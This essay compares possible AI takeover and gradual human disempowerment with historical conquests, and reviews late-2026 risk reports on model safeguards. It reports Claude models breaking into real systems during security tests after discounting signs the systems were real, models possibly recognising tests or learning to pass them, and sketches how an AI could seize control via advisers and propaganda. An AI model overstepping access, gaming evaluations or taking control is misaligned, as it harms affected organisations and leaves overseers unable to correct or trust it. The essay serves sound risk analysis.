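Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas could keep such an ideology going after it has stopped benefiting anyone.

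Competition would drive much of this. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor, and young people have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues also think fixing one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

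### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of smooth decline treat technology as the main cause of social change. They include many processes that make the decline worse and none that would slow it. Jedlička argues that people would notice the decline and form movements against it. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrived, so a smooth decline is only one possible future.

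Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and governments to use AI to prevent unrest. But they don't show that these pressures would outweigh the opposition, so Jedlička is right that the outcome remains open. The history of allotment gives some support to both views. Native people protested throughout, and Congress changed course in 1934, after a damning official report in 1928. By then, 47 years after the Dawes Act, Native people had lost about 65% of their land.

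People today also start from a much stronger position than Native Americans or Māori did. They make all the laws and own nearly all the property, whereas most Native Americans could not vote for the Congress that passed the Dawes Act. No group of settlers is waiting to buy up their property. A majority could still vote for its own decline if each step brought cheaper services or faster growth. But it could also reverse a step that went badly, as long as officials and soldiers carried out its decisions.

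Another objection is that people could use AIs that follow their instructions to protect their interests. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people in politics and negotiations. This might help a good deal, though people with more money could presumably afford better delegates. And if every company's AI followed instructions to cut costs, together they could still produce an economy with little need for people.

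### People who are provided for but have no say

Some people in the AI industry would accept this loss of influence in return for safety. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large company, who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He would have preferred another outcome, but he feared extinction more. Under this "handover", as Teslo calls it, people would live in comfort but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going.

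Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that anyone could be sure enough of an AI's benevolence to hand over control. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she says a permanent transfer would also take the choice away from later generations.

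Consent to rule by AI could be as disputed as consent to fee patents was. People who came to rely on AI for most decisions might never have agreed to be ruled by it, but others could treat their reliance as consent.

It's unclear how many people want a handover. Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one is an impression, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive has rejected the idea, but argues that his writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that handover is a poor solution but have nothing better. He considers every other plan worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

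### Safeguards and their costs

One lesson from allotment is to give people a share of AI wealth that they cannot sell, mortgage or lose to taxes. Congress did something similar in 1971, when it settled Alaska Native land claims by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to companies owned by Alaska Natives, who could not sell their shares for twenty years. Before the ban ended, Congress extended it unless a company's shareholders voted to lift it. It also protected the companies' undeveloped land from property tax and creditors. But children born after 1971 got shares only if they inherited them or the shareholders voted to issue more.

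A stake that nobody can sell can still shrink relative to the economy. Suppose a public fund owns 10% of an economy and pays out all its income, so that it never grows. If everything else grows by 20% a year, the fund will own less than 2% after ten years. People might be as comfortable as before but have far less economic influence. To keep its 10%, the fund would have to reinvest much of its income, leaving less to pay out now, or receive new shares as the economy grew, reducing what other owners hold.

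Political rights that don't depend on wealth would help only if they gave people enough power. New Zealand originally required voters to own or rent property, and communal land did not count. In 1867 Parliament created four Māori seats and let all Māori men vote for them, whether or not they had property of their own. The seats still exist, but their four members sat in a house of more than 70 and could not stop the laws that broke up Māori land. A veto over changes to people's basic rights and holdings would offer more protection, but it would also make bad rules harder to fix.

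Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AIs can own and taxing what they produce. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit reduces wealth, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt these limits, the richest and most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

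## How an AI would differ from past stronger parties

The settlers, sultans and colonial officials who took power over weaker groups were human, like the people they ruled. An advanced AI would not be human. The differences would affect bargaining, trade, law and moral concern, and some of them would favour people.

### People build the AI

The biggest advantage people have is the chance to shape an AI before it holds power. Few weaker parties have had anything like it. Native Americans had no say in what European settlers valued, nor did gorillas' ancestors have any in what humans would value.

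A few rulers did create the force that replaced them. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of enslaved Turkic youths, called mamluks, and trained them as elite soldiers. They had no family or local ties, so he expected them to be loyal to him alone, and they were. After he died in 1249, his son Turanshah began giving important posts to his own followers. The mamluks killed Turanshah in 1250, and mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. Their training had made them loyal to al-Salih but not to his dynasty, and nobody could tell that while he was alive. One branch of the family still governed the Syrian city of Hama under the mamluks, with one interruption, until 1341.

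Developers can study an AI much more closely than a sultan could study a soldier, but they may find their authority over it hard to use. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) collects historical parallels for thirteen AI risks, including the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, major investors objected, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but too many people depended on him or wanted him to stay. An AI that ran hospitals and power grids might be as hard to switch off, even if nobody disputed its owner's right to do so.

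The people in charge of AI are also a small group. Most people who would have to live with an advanced AI have no part in training it, and they could be worse off than its developers even if the developers kept control of it.

### Copies that may act as one

Britain ruled India with about a thousand senior officials and a far larger number of Indian soldiers, police and clerks, who could refuse to cooperate. In 1857 most of the Bengal army rebelled, and in the twentieth century mass refusal helped end British rule. An AI that needed more soldiers or officials could run more copies of itself, as long as it had enough chips. The copies would probably share its goals, so people would find it hard to win some of them over.

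Copying also changes how risks add up. In Filan's example, there was a 39% chance that at least one of a hundred AIs choosing independently would steal. If they were copies that always made the same choice, the chance would be only 0.5%, the same as for a single AI, but all hundred would steal together, leaving no other AIs to stop them. People might recover from an occasional theft by one AI, but probably not from a theft by all of them.

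People also gain something from an AI being copied. A developer who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them, and may be able to correct them together. Copies would also share a reputation. If one cheated a customer, anyone dealing with the others would have reason to be careful, so the AI would lose more by cheating for as long as it needed people's trust.

### A gap that may keep growing

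Some peoples caught up with a stronger invader. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback within a few decades of the Spanish invasion. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and by 1604 they had destroyed or emptied the seven main Spanish towns in their territory. Most of that territory stayed independent until the late nineteenth century. The Mapuche could catch up because they were as intelligent as the Spanish and Spanish weapons improved only slowly. People could not catch up with advanced AI by learning from it in this way, though they might keep pace for a while with the help of AIs they controlled.

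Rapid AI progress would also make agreements harder to maintain. The Anishinaabe's first lawsuit over the Robinson Treaties took 23 years to reach a Supreme Court judgment. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years. An agreement that took two years to negotiate would apply to a very different AI from the one people first had in mind. Growth can't continue forever, because chips and energy are limited, but there is no good reason to think the limit is close to human ability.

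An AI far stronger than people would have less to fear from them, as Bales notes, but it would also have less to lose by harming them.

### Different needs

Most conquerors wanted land to farm or people to work it. An AI would mainly need electricity, chips, metals and space for its machines. At first this might leave people with much of what they need, since an AI could put solar panels in deserts and data centres in cold places where few people live. But if the AI kept expanding, it would again compete with people for land.

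A human conqueror also has to live in the country he takes. He needs clean air, clean water and fertile soil, so he has a reason to look after them even if he cares nothing for the inhabitants. An AI might not have this reason, because it could do without all three.

An AI would also be immune to disease, which once protected some weaker groups. In the early nineteenth century, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. Until quinine came into general use, these diseases did more than any treaty to keep European armies out of the African interior. An AI's weak points would be its power supply and the factories that make its chips, which depend on thousands of suppliers and, for now, on human workers.

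### No common families or lifespans

Miller uses the Norman conquest of England in 1066 to show how a small military elite can take over a larger and richer society. Within twenty years, English landowners held well under a tenth of the country's land. But the two groups intermarried, and about a century after the conquest the royal treasurer wrote that free Normans and free English people were hard to tell apart. Many descendants of the English families who had lost their estates belonged to the ruling class. People could not marry into a society of AIs, although some might try to join it as digital copies of human minds.

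Kinship was never a reliable protection. Many slaveholders in the American South enslaved their own children.

Weaker groups sometimes benefited when the worst rulers died. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An AI with no natural lifespan might never be replaced by a milder successor. But it could also keep a promise for much longer than people can. Many agreements between human groups weakened after the leaders who made them died.

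Assadi doesn't think AIs would need human instincts to respect property. He points out on AXRP that hunter-gatherers usually expect a skilled hunter to share his kills. If he refuses, the others ridicule him, then shun him, and may finally kill him. If people came to respect private property because it was useful, AIs might do the same. But this doesn't answer Filan's objection that AIs might find it useful only among themselves.

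### AIs that learned from human writing

When Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519, he depended on interpreters, above all Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl and a Mayan language. AI models can already use most widely spoken languages, and they have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about justice, kindness and broken promises. An advanced AI would therefore be much less likely than the Spanish to harm people through misunderstanding.

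People may also be able to understand the AI. The historian Degroot explains in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026) that researchers can now find patterns inside language models that seem to correspond to particular concepts, much as brain scans link patterns of activity to ideas or images. Researchers can't yet use these patterns to read a model's intentions reliably, but the people who faced Cortés had no way to look inside his mind at all.

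However, a stronger party can understand people without caring about them. Cortés learned through Malintzin which cities resented Aztec rule, and he used that knowledge to recruit them. An AI that knew people's fears and quarrels well could be more persuasive than any of its human opponents.

### Three small armies

How much these differences matter depends partly on how large an advantage a stronger party needs to win. Kokotajlo (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, compared three Iberian commanders of the early sixteenth century and argued that a small advantage can be enough.

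| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European troops | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Aim | The Aztec Empire | The Inca Empire | Strategic ports |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Some Inca generals | Rulers in conflict with their neighbours |
| Epidemic | Smallpox during the war | Plague before he arrived | None that helped him |
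| Trouble on his own side | Defeated a Spanish force that came to arrest him | Fought other conquistadors | Lost his post to rivals |

The Spanish had steel armour, horses and guns, but they could still be outnumbered and killed, and some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised in the Canary Islands and along the African coast. They knew which promises they could safely break. An AI would have no experience of conquest, but superior intelligence might make up for it.

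If he is right, an AI could take over without futuristic weapons or an army of robots. Better software for drones, hacking and propaganda might be enough. People could do the fighting, as they did for Cortés, most of whose fighters were Native people with their own reasons to attack the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war in which only one side has AI advisers, and that side wins but ends up under the advisers' control.

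Other writers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. He added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's campaign supports his position, though capturing ports is easier than conquering an empire.

Kokotajlo also denies choosing only convenient cases. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. He adds that the conquistadors had few failures, but they had more than he allows. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four came back. The Mapuche repeatedly defeated the Spanish, and Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. These failures do not refute Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that a small force can occasionally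 conquer a large society, but they do mean that his three cases cannot show how often one would succeed. He also says that he is not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

### Whether history is evidence about AI

Miller concludes more broadly from many of the same conquests that the stronger party usually decides the future and the weaker one loses nearly all its influence. His examples also include allies who stayed to rule. In 1644 a Ming dynasty general let Manchu forces through the Great Wall to help him defeat rebels, and the Manchus went on to rule China until 1912. Miller thinks people might similarly bring in a powerful AI during an emergency and then be unable to remove it. He also compares AI to the East India Company, which went to India to trade and ended up collecting taxes and running an army.

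Assadi draws the more hopeful lesson that conquerors rarely take everything. Both can be right, because winning a war and deciding what to leave the losers are separate matters. Moctezuma's heirs received pensions after the conquest of Mexico, while the Native population fell by more than three-quarters within a century, mostly from epidemics. The weaker party would seem to have fared much better in a history of the family than in one of the whole population.

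The surviving records are also misleading, because groups that survived are better documented. Historians can follow the Moctezuma family's lawsuits because the family survived to bring them. The Beothuk of Newfoundland died out as a people in the nineteenth century, and only a few hundred words of their language remain. Ancient DNA suggests that newcomers replaced about 90% of Britain's gene pool within a few centuries of 2500 BC. Nobody knows how much of this was due to violence, and no list of conquests based on written sources would include it.

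Suppose 100 groups came under a stronger power, and 40 were destroyed while 60 kept something. If records survive for 10 of the destroyed groups and 50 of the others, a historian relying on them will conclude that one group in six was destroyed, when the true figure was two in five. But records can also exaggerate how common conquest was, because people write more books about dramatic victories than about failed invasions or neighbours who left each other alone.

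Writers then choose from what is left. Miller looked for cases that matched each of his risks, so his collection shows that such things can happen but not how likely they are. When a reader suggested including successful defences, Miller agreed that they would have made the article stronger. Assadi's examples have the opposite bias, because he supports his rule mostly with groups that survived and treats Tasmania as an exception. Farrell and colleagues used a better method, starting with every tribe they could find in the historical record and then checking what land each one has now. Even their list leaves out tribes that disappeared before anyone wrote about them.

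How persuasive a vivid example is has little to do with how likely it is to recur. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories communicate risks well but predict badly, because most are too specific to be probable and reduce complicated events to a short chain of causes. One alternative is to take a reference class, a group of similar past events, and ask how often they ended badly. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects several such classes for AI, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The answer depends largely on the class chosen, and someone who compares AI with new technologies will be much less worried than someone who compares it with invading armies.

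History is more useful for working out what each kind of protection depends on. The Tasmanian settlers had no use for Aboriginal labour, which partly explains what they did, whether or not Tasmania was typical. An AI with no use for human labour would also lack that reason for restraint. This inference is sound, but we can't use it to calculate the chance that people would survive.

### Arrangements people could make in advance

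In March 1621 the Wampanoag leader Massasoit made an alliance with the English colonists at Plymouth. About half the colonists had died over the winter. Epidemics had recently killed a large part of Massasoit's own people, and he wanted support against the neighbouring Narragansett. Each side promised not to harm the other, and Wampanoag people helped the colonists grow food. The peace lasted for the rest of Massasoit's life. By 1675 colonists heavily outnumbered Native people in southern New England, and the colonists went to war with his son Metacom. Metacom was killed, and colonists sold many of the captives into slavery overseas.

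Massasoit was the stronger party in 1621 and got a reasonable agreement with the colonists. It failed because of the commitment problem, since by 1675 the colonists no longer needed the Wampanoag and no one else would enforce it. Any agreement people make now with AIs or their developers has to last even if the other side stops needing them and no one else will enforce it.

One possible arrangement is to give the public a stake in AI companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. If the fund held 5% of the company, its stake would be worth about $6 per person alive for every trillion dollars of the company's value. Larger stakes could support people who had lost their jobs, as long as courts and companies still honoured the shares. Such stakes would protect people more from the human owners of AI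 than from an AI that could ignore the courts.

People could also write limits on AI into constitutions, which are harder to change than ordinary laws. The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress banned it from the first day it could. Under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That rule still holds, and small states have the votes to defend it. A constitutional limit on AI would likewise last longer if people controlled something the AI needed, such as permission to build data centres, and could physically withhold it.

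Voluntary limits are weaker. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whether or not he is right, the company could revise its promise when it became inconvenient, without any AI taking power.

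Training an AI to keep its agreements could solve the problem differently, because the AI would hold itself to them. It would have to keep its word to people who could no longer punish it, and build the same habit into any newer AIs it designed. The mamluks show that training can produce a narrower loyalty than its designer wanted. Researchers have had some success in getting current models' good behaviour to carry over to new situations, but nobody can yet test a situation in which people can no longer punish the AI.

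A slower pace would give people more time to work on all of these. It would also protect people without relying on a future AI's promises, since companies and governments would have to enforce it now. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some training to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders wanted AI development as a whole to slow down soon. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so each would want proof that its rivals were slowing down too. Cotra warns that it is too early to rely on outside checks, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Good scores on tests of an AI's behaviour may only mean that it has learned to pass them.

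### Obligations in both directions

Degroot asks what people owe to AIs, which he calls "our potential synthetic descendants". He sees disturbing echoes of colonialism in how people, as the stronger party, exploit increasingly capable machines. He leaves open whether AIs can really think, but argues that the echoes matter even if AIs never do. He thinks alignment should help machines understand what they are instead of enslaving them, and that this may also be the best way to a good future for people.

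Salib and Goldstein also want people to treat AIs better, but their proposal rests on what each side gains from trade. Degroot's is closer to an appeal to fairness. It may be ethically right if AIs have interests of their own, but it is uncertain protection for people, because nothing would oblige a stronger AI to treat them well in return. The Plymouth colonists owed the Wampanoag a great deal, but that debt did little to protect the Wampanoag fifty years later.

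People still have practical reasons to take the idea seriously. An AI that people had treated badly might have a grievance to act on, or at least a reason to expect more bad treatment. Future models will also learn from records of how people treated earlier ones. They might conclude that the strong should be considerate towards the weak, or that nobody expects the strong to be. But giving AIs more freedom too early could leave people without the control they would need if something went wrong.

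### How secure people's position was in late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It said first that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. It also said that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. It listed limitations, including that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly in larger models and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

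In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

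So people had an advantage, but it depended largely on the condition that developers were working hardest to change. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

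METR had much more access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the reasoning behind them.

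Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR also discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges overstates the case by calling the arrangement no check at all, since METR has published criticism that Anthropic could have blocked. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, and only a law could fully solve that problem.

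Developers had already lost some control over their models in small ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted signs that the systems were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. It reported three cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which came to light in August while staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.
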